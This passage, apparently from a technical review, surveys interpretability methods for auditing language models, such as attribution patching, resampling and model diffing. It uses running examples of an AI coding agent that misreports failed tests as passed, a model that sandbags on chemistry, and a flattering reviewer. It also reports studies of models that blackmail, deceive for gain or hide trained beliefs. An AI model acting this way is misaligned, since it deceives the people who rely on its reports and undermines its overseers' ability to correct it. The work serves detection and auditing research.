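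- **Products** need a different rule, because the MLPs in models like Llama multiply two values that both depend on the input. If the values are 3 and 4, activation times gradient gives each of them a score of 12, although their product is only 12. RelP halves the gradient, so each gets 6.

These rules affect only the backward pass, so the model's output stays the same. Arora and colleagues, who developed the method at the same time, prove that it preserves the total score from layer to layer.

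Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with real activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

Dividing a fixed total among components gives different scores from ablation when the components are redundant. Suppose the metric is $\min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$ and both activations are 1, so either component alone would be enough to keep the metric at 1. The table compares this case with the original example.

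| Method | One component, $h = 2$ | Two components, each 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients, one component at a time | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| RelP | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Only RelP finds the redundant components, which helps an auditor looking for candidates. But its score of 0.5 doesn't predict the effect of removing one of them, which would leave the metric unchanged.

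Freezing the attention weights also has a drawback. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend, and RelP doesn't count that kind of influence. This may matter little for finding a circuit that performs well. Arora and colleagues report a score of 0.01 for RelP, where 0 is perfect, on *MIB*'s version of the names task in Llama 3.1. The omission could matter more for the coding agent, if its lie depends on which lines of the test log it attends to.

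The original version of RelP multiplies its gradients by the difference between two prompts' activations. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues leave free-form text and cases without a known second prompt to future work.

### Subject-verb agreement without the second prompt

Arora and colleagues tested attribution with and without pairs on the same four grammar tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. The simplest task uses a subject alone ("The parents"). Another puts a second noun between the subject and the verb ("The secretaries near the cars"). The other two use relative clauses, with the verb either inside the clause ("The athlete that the managers") or after it ("The athlete that the managers like").

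In the paired condition, each neuron's reference value was its activation on the counterpart sentence. The nearly perfect circuits of about 200 neurons described earlier came from RelP in this condition. With integrated gradients, circuits built from activations inside the MLPs were about 100 times smaller than those built from the MLPs' outputs.

In the unpaired condition, the search used only the original sentences, and the reference value was zero. Activations inside the MLPs still gave considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives, and RelP still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. Both results held whether the final test used mean or zero ablation. Arora and colleagues don't give an unpaired counterpart to the figure of 200 neurons, so the experiment doesn't show how much precision is lost without pairs.

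Their results on *MIB* give some idea of how much is lost without pairs. With activations from paired prompts as reference values, ordinary gradient attribution in Llama 3.1 averaged 0.08 over five tasks, the same as RelP. With average activations as reference values, gradient attribution's score worsened to 0.15, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. As with *MIB*'s other results, the final test favours methods that use pairs.

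The unpaired grammar experiment used one prompt at a time but still compared two answers. For "The parents", the metric in both the search and the final test was the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Much of the general machinery, like $A$ in the earlier worked example, can therefore cancel in the subtraction without a second prompt.

The sentences also still came from templates. Arora and colleagues count a neuron at each token position as a separate component, so averaging its score over many sentences requires corresponding words to be at the same positions, which they aren't in records of real conversations.

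The experiment therefore supports single-prompt attribution when researchers can name the alternative output in advance. That might be possible for the coding agent if its lie consists of writing "passed" instead of "failed". The review of the business plan has no defined alternative output, so the experiment doesn't cover it.

### Leaving out the second answer

In another experiment, Arora and colleagues used a single prompt and no contrasting answer. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", and started its reply with "Answer:" so that the next token would be the city. The metric was the sum of the five highest logits. They kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5 percent of that sum, which left 257 neurons.

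From these, Arora and colleagues picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions, which another model had written automatically. The neurons fell into six groups, four for the ideas of a capital, a state, Dallas and Texas, and two for the outputs "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant, which could change the model's top prediction for every group except "state". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

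This is good evidence that attribution from one prompt can find real steps in a computation. But two manual steps partly substituted for a contrast. First, Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons that seemed to carry no information about the task because they were active in every dataset and at many token positions.

These neurons can have high scores. In another case study, the user describes a habit, such as lifting heavy weights at the gym, and the model fills in the gender field of an imaginary encyclopedia entry about the user. Seven of the 12 neurons appear in the results, with average scores between 2.9 and 13.5 percent. A neuron that responds to references to gender identity scores 10 percent on the relevant prompts. Without the manual step, an auditor would see both kinds of neuron near the top of the list.

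Second, the researchers knew what to look for, because an earlier study of a different model had already found the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. This let them recognise the 23 relevant neurons and set aside the other 234. An auditor who traces a flattering review doesn't know which steps to expect.

Labels can replace some of this prior knowledge. Arora and colleagues ran the model on 10,000 addition problems, traced each one separately, and looked for neurons whose scores depended on the last digit of the answer. For each of the ten digits, they found a neuron that separated the sums ending in that digit from the rest with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. As a check, they also grouped the sums by their remainder after division by other numbers. For divisors that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7, the AUROCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, close to chance. This approach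 doesn't need matched prompts, but it needs reliable labels, which are much harder to get for deception than for sums.

### Attribution graphs

The Dallas example originated in work on attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs from learned features instead of neurons. It uses transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but are trained to produce an MLP's output from its input, using a few active features. The features of a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to later layers. Replacing the language model's MLPs with transcoders gives a "replacement model" that is easier to trace.

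An attribution graph describes what the replacement model does on one prompt. According to the documentation of the software package *circuit-tracer*, the graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and error nodes, which stand for the part of the MLPs' output that the transcoders fail to reproduce. Each connection shows the direct effect of one node on another. The researcher can set a feature to a different value and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

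Attribution graphs don't need a second prompt, but researchers have to decide which graphs and features are worth studying. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tries to automate this. It started with 1,000 short Wikipedia snippets, after filtering out those with uninformative next tokens. GPT-5.4 rated how interesting the graphs were, and people reviewed the ten it rated highest and found two of interest.

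One of the two came from a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North", which Gemma 2 2B continued with "Fork". Many of the active features related to rivers, although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". This suggests it was already planning to name a river when it wrote "Fork". The example is encouraging for audits because nobody had to specify river planning in advance. But two graphs in 1,000 is a low yield, and a graph that shows a lie could easily get a low rating for general interest.

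The replacement model may also compute the answer differently from the original. Wu and Barez (2026) object in *Query Circuits* that such models often fail to reproduce the original activations accurately. Arora and colleagues avoid this source of error by tracing the original model's neurons, but these are often harder to interpret than the replacement model's components.

### Tracing without a metric

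Two years before the neuron experiments, Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, had done without a metric altogether. Their method traces how the model built its final activation, whatever output that activation leads to:

1. Start from the residual stream at the last token, after the final layer.
2. Split this vector into the vectors that were added to produce it. These are the earlier residual stream, the MLP's output and the contributions of each attention head from each token.
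3. Score each of these by how close it is to the sum. Keep those above a threshold, such as 3 percent.
4. Go to the points those vectors came from and repeat, back to the input.

If $y$ is the sum and $z_j$ is one of the vectors in it, the closeness and importance of $z_j$ are

$$p_j = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j \rVert_1,\; 0\big), \qquad \text{importance}_j = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}$$

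where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Take the vectors (4, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1), whose sum is (4, 2). Their closeness values are 4, 2 and 0, so their importance is two thirds, one third and zero. The vector (−1, 1) gets no credit even though it changed both entries of the sum. A component that works by suppressing an honest answer could disappear from the routes in the same way.

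On the names task in GPT-2 small, the routes consisted largely of heads from the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. They also included several general heads that appeared in nearly every route, whatever the sentence. Ferrando and Voita then traced sentences with three different names and took the difference in how often each head appeared, which removed the general heads. So they could find the relevant heads without a contrast, but needed one to separate those heads from the general ones.

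Ferrando and Voita also found that the result can depend on which contrast researchers choose. In the greater-than task, a model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should give a number above 32. Earlier work compared these sentences with a prompt whose starting year ends in "01". They found that all the heads that mattered for the original sentences still mattered for this prompt, because the model still had to avoid "00". The heads responsible for the comparison became less important when the starting year ended in "00".

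Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching is fragile and its results subjective. A defender of patching could reply that the results differ because the two templates test different things. But to prefer "00", a researcher has to realise that "01" still requires a comparison. This is easy to notice with two-digit numbers, but a similar problem would be much harder to notice in a prompt meant to switch off deception.

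Tracing is also fast. It took 5 seconds to process 50 sentences about names, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated search based on patching. This speed allowed Ferrando and Voita to study 1,000 ordinary web sentences in Llama 2 7B. They found some heads that were generally important, such as those that attend to the previous token or join the pieces of a word, and others that were active only for code or for particular languages.

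The routes are much less useful for isolating a specific behaviour. In Arora and colleagues' comparison on *MIB*, where lower scores are better, the routes averaged 0.59, not far from the 0.74 of random circuits. On the names task they did worse than random (0.83 against 0.74). The test measures how well a method finds what separates one answer from another, which the routes are not designed to do.

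Contextual decomposition also avoids hand-made examples, but it still relies on an implicit comparison. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) split each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and calculate how both pass through the model. On three standard tasks, this took seconds to identify the attention heads in manually found circuits, with an average AUROC of 97 percent. But researchers must first choose which part counts as relevant. Hsu and colleagues often use the deviation from an average activation, which raises the same problems as mean ablation.

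### Noise in individual prompts

Most of the circuits in the grammar and names experiments come from scores averaged over many sentences, but an auditor may have only one suspicious conversation. Wu and Barez studied circuits for individual prompts and found that they are harder to identify. On the names task in GPT-2 small, with a limit of 1,000 connections, a circuit found from a single sentence recovered on average less than half of the model's performance on that sentence. A circuit found from the whole dataset recovered about 65 percent of the model's performance on the dataset.

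Wu and Barez give two reasons. Gradients are noisy, and averaging over many prompts dilutes connections that score highly on only a few. Scores for single connections also ignore how the connections work together. Using more integrated gradients steps did not help.

Their solution is to write nine paraphrases of the prompt, build one circuit from the original and one from each paraphrase, and keep the circuit that best reproduces the model's behaviour on the original. For multiple-choice exam questions in Llama 3.2 1B, a circuit chosen this way needed 5,000 of the model's 386,713 connections, or 1.3 percent, to score about 0.6 out of 1 for faithfulness. The standard method needed 200,000 connections to reach the same score.

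Choosing the best of ten circuits on the same question used to judge them could inflate the results by luck. Two checks suggest that luck isn't the main explanation. The best of ten random circuits scored near 0.2 until it had more than 50,000 connections. And for one sentence about names, six circuits were found from different versions of it and compared with the circuit for the whole task. All seven shared 66 of their 500 connections.

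Single prompts also make the usual faithfulness score unstable, because it divides by the difference between two runs, and on one prompt that difference can be tiny. On one marketing question, the full model's metric was −0.04, its metric on a second version of the question was −0.16, and the circuit's was 0.10. The usual formula gives a faithfulness of about 2.2, as if the circuit were more than perfect. Wu and Barez instead measure the circuit's distance from the full model:

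$$\text{NDF}(C) = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m(\text{full}) - m(C)}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{second prompt})}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

Here the circuit scores 0, because it is further from the full model than the second prompt is.

As the formula shows, the method explains one prompt but still uses a second. For exam questions, Wu and Barez keep the answer options and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?". Their metric compares the correct option with the average of the others. Wu and Barez note that a different second prompt would yield a different circuit. *MIB* changes the option labels from letters to numbers, so it mainly finds the connections that match an answer to its label. For the chemistry sandbagger, removing the question would remove both the chemistry and the sandbagging, so the circuit would include components for both.

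### A metric for a long answer

Every method here except information flow routes needs a number to explain, which is easy to define for standard tasks. *Beyond Patching* (2026) lists which metrics suit which tasks. Name and pronoun tasks have two competing tokens, such as "he" and "she". Subject-verb agreement has about 1,100 pairs of verbs. The greater-than task has a set of acceptable numbers, so the metric has to combine their probabilities. The correct outputs can be listed for all of these tasks, but there is no such list for a long deceptive answer.

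One option is to include every word. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, calculate a feature's effect on each token of a sampled answer and take the average:

$$a(v) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} v \cdot \frac{\partial \tilde{\ell}_t}{\partial v}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\tilde{\ell}_t$ is the logit of the token at step $t$ minus the average logit of the whole vocabulary. The subtraction cancels anything that raises all tokens equally, so it provides a weak contrast without a second answer.

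Averaging a feature's effect over all tokens can still hide a feature that produces a lie. Suppose the coding agent's report has 200 tokens, and one feature adds 6 to the logit of the false word "passed" and nothing to any other token. Its average effect is 0.03. A feature that adds 0.5 to every token by keeping the report in technical English averages 0.5 and ranks far above it. Cho and colleagues also score only features active on the prompt, so a decision the agent makes while writing would not appear as a feature of its own.

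The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intact and ablated models' predictions can also be computed without an alternative answer. *Circuit Condensation* uses it to check whether a circuit reproduces the full model's predictions as well as its choice of answer. But like the loss in optimal ablation, it doesn't distinguish changes in lying or flattery from changes in style and punctuation.

An auditor could instead focus on the decisive word and attribute the logit of "passed" minus the logit of "failed". This works best if both words are still plausible just before that point. If the agent has already written "I'm pleased to confirm that all tests have", then "passed" is almost certain, and attribution mostly finds the mechanisms that complete the sentence. The decision to lie came earlier, and the auditor would have to find where.

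Because the auditor knows that a test failed, they could also write an honest report and measure how much more probable the model finds its own. With $y$ for the agent's report and $y'$ for the honest one, the metric is

$$m = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y' \mid x)$$

This extends the contrast between "are" and "is" to whole texts, but the two reports will differ in wording and length as well as honesty. For the business plan, the auditor would first have to decide what a fair review looks like. Results may also depend on how the agent worded its report. Cho and colleagues found that answers with similar meanings can come from different patterns of features, so tracing one wording may not explain the others.

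Arora and colleagues' experiment on gender suggests that an auditor could instead get the model's assessment in one word. The auditor could add the question "Did all the tests pass?" after the agent's report, start the reply with "Answer:", and trace the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". This provides a clear metric and a defined alternative. But the model might answer by rereading its own report, in which case the trace would explain how it repeated the lie rather than why it first produced it. With the business plan, the model might give a frank one-word answer after five paragraphs of flattery, so the trace might not explain the flattery.

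The most direct measure of flattery would be a score from a second model that reads the whole review. Ordinary gradients can't pass through sampled words, so the auditor would have to ablate a component, sample new reviews and have them scored. At 20 reviews per neuron, testing 257 candidates would take 5,140 reviews, which is feasible, but testing all 459,000 neurons would take more than nine million. The auditor would therefore need attribution with one of the less direct metrics to produce the shortlist.

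## Contrasts between samples and between models

A researcher can find a contrast without changing the input. A language model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the coding agent might lie in 30 runs of one prompt and tell the truth in another 20. The researcher can then compare the lying runs with the truthful ones. If every run shows the behaviour, the researcher can give the same text to an earlier version of the model, which may not show it.

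Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain of thought is poor evidence of what caused an answer, because the model could have reasoned in many other ways. Their method, resampling, keeps the first part of the reasoning and has the model generate the rest again many times. They used it on four reasoning models in a scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail. Removing the sentences about self-preservation hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, although someone reading one transcript could easily have taken self-preservation for the motive. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect.

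### Finding where a model commits to deceiving

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) apply resampling to deception. They placed models in five situations where lying would benefit them. A card player announces the rank of cards laid face down, a guide earns a fee for every instruction given to someone in a maze, a financial adviser earns the highest commission on the worst product, a car seller knows of hidden defects, and a job candidate could invent a better offer. No prompt tells the model to deceive, and whether a move is labelled deceptive follows mechanically from the situation. For example, the card player's move is deceptive if any card doesn't match the announced rank.

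The models were three small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 (Qwen 7B, Qwen 14B and Llama 8B) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample the same prompt repeatedly until it has produced both honest and deceptive answers, and keep one of each.
2. Cut the reasoning after sentence $k$ and let the model write 50 continuations. The share that ends in deception is $\hat{p}(k)$.
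3. Use binary search to find the earliest cut after which more than half of the continuations are deceptive, then add cuts wherever the rate rises most.
4. Mark a commitment juncture at any sentence that raises the rate by more than 0.3:

$$\Delta_k = \hat{p}(k) - \hat{p}(k-1) > 0.3$$

Suppose 11 of 50 continuations are deceptive after sentence 30 and 31 of 50 after sentence 31. The rate rises from 0.22 to 0.62, so sentence 31 is a juncture. With 50 samples at each point, the standard error of the difference between two rates is at most about 0.1, so chance alone would rarely produce a jump of 0.3 between two given sentences. The search takes a lot of compute, though. Each chain of thought needed 14 or 15 cuts, or more than 700 continuations, and the whole dataset took six weeks on about 24 GPUs.

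The junctures make sense to human readers. Merrill and Srivastava showed online workers the reasoning up to a juncture, with or without the critical sentence. A majority of workers expected deception in 26.1 percent of the examples without the sentence and in 78.7 percent with it. Classifiers could also predict junctures in a situation they hadn't been trained on. Those that used attention patterns had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.73, while those that used only the words never exceeded 0.55. The models' internal activity therefore contains information about commitment that is missing from the words they produce.

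### Patching between continuations

At a juncture, the researcher has a deceptive sentence $s_D$ and can sample an honest alternative from the same starting point $p$. The two branches share the prompt and all the earlier reasoning, so they match more closely than most pairs of written prompts. Merrill and Srivastava patched attention heads from the honest branch into the deceptive one. Their metric was the average log-probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens:

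$$\ell = \frac{1}{|s_D|}\sum_{j} \log P(s_{D,j} \mid p, s_{D,<j}), \qquad \text{reduction} = 1 - e^{\,\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell}$$

If patching lowers the typical probability of a token from 0.6 to 0.3, the reduction is 50 percent.

Merrill and Srivastava ranked the heads by attribution patching on the card game and kept the smallest set that gave a reduction of at least 50 percent on validation examples. The sets had 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8 to 8.3 percent of each model's total. The table gives the percentage reductions on new examples from the card game. For the middle column, they patched the same heads with activations from deceptive sentences in unrelated chains of thought, averaged over ten donors.

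| Model | Honest branch | Unrelated deceptive sentences | Random heads, honest branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen 7B | 57.6 | 32.5 | 10.4 |
| R1-Distill Qwen 14B | 53.2 | 34.3 | 13.6 |
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 45.5 | 34.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.4 | 67.1 | 27.9 |

The chosen heads matter more than random ones. They also transferred to the other situations, where patching from the honest branch gave reductions of 30.7 to 77.3 percent. But on the card game, activations from other deceptive sentences produced more than half of the effect in every model, and almost nine tenths of it in GPT-OSS-20B. Merrill and Srivastava point out that the metric is the probability of one exact sentence, so inserting almost any foreign activations will lower it. In another control, they added an average direction pointing towards deception to the same heads, which gave reductions of only 4.4 to 21.1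 percent.

None of the controls uses a second deceptive sentence from the same starting point. The honest sentence differs from the deceptive one in wording and plan as well as honesty. A control with a differently worded lie would show how much of the reduction comes from honesty.

The close match between the branches also limits what patching can find. The branches share the same tokens, and therefore the same activations, until the first word that differs, which the model sampled at random. Whatever made the model likely to deceive at that point is present in both branches, so it cancels when they are compared. Patching can find heads that carry the choice through the rest of the sentence, but not the reason the choice was likely. For example, if the coding agent has already concluded that the overseer won't check, both branches contain that conclusion. To study it, the researcher would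 have to cut the reasoning earlier, at a point where the agent reaches the conclusion in only some samples.

Merrill and Srivastava also tested whether the heads affect a model's later behaviour. In R1-Distill Qwen 7B, they computed the average difference between honest and deceptive activations at the chosen heads and added it while the model wrote the first 50 tokens after a cut. They chose starting points with high rates of deception. The rate fell in every situation, on average from 63.0 to 51.9 percent. The effect is modest, but the steering was brief, so the model could still return to the deceptive plan later.

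*Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that deceptive answers are unstable, and that disturbing the input, output or activations easily makes a model revert to honesty. Steering the chosen heads therefore has to outperform an unrelated disturbance of the same size.

### When resampling fails

Many deceptive answers have no juncture. The share that have at least one ranged from 16.0 percent in GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2 percent in R1-Distill Qwen 7B. This may be because deception is already likely at the start, so its probability has little room to jump, or because the reasoning drifts towards deception gradually.

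Macar and colleagues found gradual drift in a related case. They gave a 14B reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and selected 40 chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sharp rise at any one sentence. A search for a single turning point would miss an influence spread over the whole chain of thought.

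Resampling also requires behaviour that varies. For this reason, Macar and colleagues studied bias in hiring decisions using a model whose answers varied considerably. If the coding agent lies in all 50 runs, there is no honest branch to patch from. Researchers could insert an honest sentence by hand, but this may not work well. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns had little effect on the outcome, while sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced itself had much larger effects.

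The samples also need labels. For the coding agent, a program can compare the report with the test log. Macar and colleagues used a second language model to decide which answers counted as blackmail, and a similar judge could sort reviews of the business plan into more and less flattering ones. The chemistry sandbagger's samples are harder to label because some of its wrong answers may be honest mistakes. Comparing right and wrong samples might therefore find the components for knowing chemistry instead of those for sandbagging.

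Mechanical labels avoid disputes about intent because they don't depend on it. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that in the maze, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the guide misread the map. The earlier doubt about role-play applies to the card game, since bluffing is part of the game.

### The same text in two models

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, defines model diffing as the search for differences in features or circuits between two models. One model is usually a later version of the other. Comparing them can supply a contrast that no prompt could. The auditor of the model that sandbags on chemistry needed the same chemistry question with and without sandbagging, and an earlier version that does its best on chemistry provides the case without it.

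In the worked example, the component $S$ had an activation of 2 on every prompt, so mean ablation gave it a score of 0. If its activation is 0 in the earlier version of the model, comparing the two versions gives $S$ the correct score of 10. But training usually changes many components. If it also raised another component's activation from 0 to 3 for an unrelated reason, and that component adds 4 to the metric per unit, the component would score 12 and rank above $S$.

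The comparison doesn't even need text that triggers the behaviour, at least for some models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms, each finetuned on a narrow subject. Some had learned false facts about baking cakes or had trained on bad medical advice, and one had come to love cats. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

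$$\bar{\delta}_j = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{\text{finetuned}}_j(x) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x)\big]$$

They translated these differences into related words and added the differences to the finetuned model's activations while it wrote. The cake model's differences gave words like "culinary". When the cat model was steered with its own difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a cosy cat coffee.

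To measure how useful this was, they gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe what each model had been finetuned for. A second model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. With the activation differences and five questions to the models, the agent scored at least 2 for 91 percent of the finetuned models. The best agent without the differences did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 questions. A grade of 2 requires little more than the general subject, such as cake baking. For grades of at least 4, which require specific details, the figures were 30 percent and 1 percent.

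### Are the traces realistic?

Minder and colleagues doubt that results like these would carry over to ordinary training. Broad finetuning of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. When they compared a narrowly finetuned chat model with the original model from before its chat training, they could still identify the subject of the narrow finetuning, so it left a stronger trace than the much broader chat training.

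They suspect overfitting, because when every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring cake-related text. To test this, they replaced the part of the finetuned model's activations along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's values, which amounts to patching between models. Three models became worse at predicting the finetuning documents, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text.

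Mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data mostly removed the traces. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In some cases, the models also learned the false facts less well. Minder and colleagues recommend training organisms with as much unrelated data as possible, as long as they still learn the intended behaviour.

Comparing the models' outputs can work where the activation differences become hard to read. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract the original model's logit for every next token from the finetuned model's. They then count how often each token is among the 100 whose logits rose most, typically over 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts. This method found more relevant words than the activation differences did at every mixture of finetuning and unrelated data they tried, including one with twice as much unrelated data as finetuning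 data.

They also tested a model with 52 false beliefs about what earns a high score from reward models, the AI systems that score answers during training. Its developers had trained it to hide these beliefs. The method found words related to at least a third of them, such as "chocolate" for the belief that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. Words for colours appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, because the relevant belief concerned answers in Spanish. The text therefore doesn't have to trigger the behaviour, but the choice of text still affects what the comparison finds.

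Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested weight, activation and output comparisons on the same models with hidden behaviours. The activation and output comparisons fail unless the behaviour leaves some trace on ordinary text. Weight comparison doesn't need this trace but fails in other cases. They also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. Some apparent detections turned up in the controls too, so they reflected the finetuning data and not the hidden behaviour. An auditor with only the original model for comparison couldn't tell these from real detections.

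A crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, allows a more detailed comparison by learning a single dictionary of features for two models. Researchers then look for features that matter in only one of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that such differences can come partly from how the dictionary is trained. In an artificial test where the shared and exclusive factors were known, the two kinds of feature seemed to differ with one combination of dictionary size and number of factors but not with another. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models from different families and presents it as a first step that must be checked with other methods.

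### Which weight changes matter?

A list of words like "cake" and "culinary" shows an auditor what a model learned but not which parts of the model produce the behaviour. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find those parts.

The ordinary form of the method needs contrastive pairs. It learns a score $s_i$ for every component. At each training step, a program picks a random budget $k$ for the number of components to keep, and gives each component a weight between 0 and 1:

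$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the program chooses $c_k$ so that the weights add up to the budget. Each component then takes the value

$$\alpha_i \cdot (\text{its own activation}) + (1 - \alpha_i) \cdot (\text{its activation on the second prompt})$$

and the scores change so that the model keeps its original answer as well as possible.

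If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, their weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 with a budget of 1, and about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 with a budget of 2. Every weight rises with the budget and the order never changes, so larger circuits contain the smaller ones. One training run therefore ranks all the components, while older methods that learn which components to keep need a new run for each circuit size.

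On *MIB*'s hidden test set, the method averaged 5.6 and the next-best entry averaged 1.95, where higher is better. However, circuits also score higher on this measure if they exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer, and large circuits get the most weight. On a second measure, which counts how often the right answer still wins and gives small circuits more weight, the method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind.

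The other form of the method replaces the pair of prompts with a pair of models. It mixes their weights instead of activations:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{later}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{earlier}} - \theta_{\text{later}})$$

A weight returns to its value before finetuning where $\alpha$ is 1 and keeps its finetuned value where $\alpha$ is 0. The mixed model writes several answers to each prompt, and a judge model scores them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the ranking to favour changes that make high-scoring answers more likely. The metric can therefore be a judgement of a whole answer.

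Arora and colleagues tested this on a behaviour that finetuning had added to two Llama models. Restoring 1 percent of the weights in the 8B model, or 2 percent in the 1B model, largely removed the behaviour. The 8B model's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following fell by at most 3 percentage points. When a gradient-based ranking chose the same share of weights to restore, the model's instruction-following score fell by 27 points. This suggests that the method separated the behaviour from other abilities, although the judge scored only the behaviour.

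This result shows that undoing those changes is enough to remove the behaviour, but undoing others might work too, and the result doesn't explain what the changes compute. The ranking also depends on the judge. If a judge of flattery mistakes rudeness for candour, the method may find the weights that make the model polite.

Still, this method seems better suited to the business plan than any single-prompt attribution method. The judge can read the whole review, and nobody has to choose a decisive word. The finished model doesn't have to vary between samples either, as long as some mixtures of the old and new weights do.

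### Without a clean earlier model

Comparisons between versions assume that the auditor has an earlier version without the behaviour. Outsiders often don't, particularly for models whose developers keep the weights private. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, show how to construct a substitute when the suspect model's weights are available. They take a public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then compute the remaining difference on new prompts, for example as

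$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{public}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers. If a hidden behaviour never appears in the ordinary prompts, the public model doesn't learn it, so prompts that trigger it should give unusually high scores.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 518 groups of prompts, most of them on everyday subjects. One suspect model produced a Voldemort quotation when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter didn't trigger the quotation but still scored about 6 standard deviations above ordinary ones, which would give an auditor a clue. Another suspect model sandbagged on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. Multiple-choice questions as a group scored more than 12 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, measured by the angle between activations,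 so the auditor didn't need the password.

The method still needs a public model that is free of the behaviour. It also fails if the behaviour appears on ordinary prompts, because the public model then learns to copy it. For the chemistry sandbagger, the auditor would have to leave chemistry out of the matching prompts, but the public model might then differ from the suspect on chemistry only because it wasn't trained to match it there. Haselhorst and colleagues add that a difference between a model before and after its chat training can't show that anyone intended the difference. They found such differences on politically sensitive topics in Chinese models and left open whether they were deliberate.

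A behaviour that was already present before finetuning is even harder to trace. According to earlier research that Minder and colleagues cite, finetuning mostly adjusts abilities that a model already has. If the business reviewer learned to flatter during pretraining, the versions before and after finetuning both flatter, so the mechanism won't show up as a difference between them. Restoring the old weights wouldn't remove the flattery either. An auditor could go back to a version from early in training, but one early enough not to flatter might also be unable to review a business plan.

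## Searching for mechanisms without naming the behaviour

An auditor of the business reviewer may not know to look for flattery. Unsupervised methods start from the model rather than from a description of a behaviour. One approach examines the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the model's activations. Another, unsupervised steering, searches for vectors that most change the activations in later layers when added at an early layer.

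### Picking features without a pair

For each activation $h$, a sparse autoencoder computes a long list of feature values $z$ and a reconstruction $\hat{h}$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so an inactive feature has a value of exactly 0. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_h\Big[\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\Big]$$

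The squared error measures how inaccurate the reconstruction is, the sum penalises using many features at once, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Each feature's direction is a column of $W_d$ with length 1. Researchers can turn a feature up or down by adding or subtracting a multiple of this direction while the model runs.

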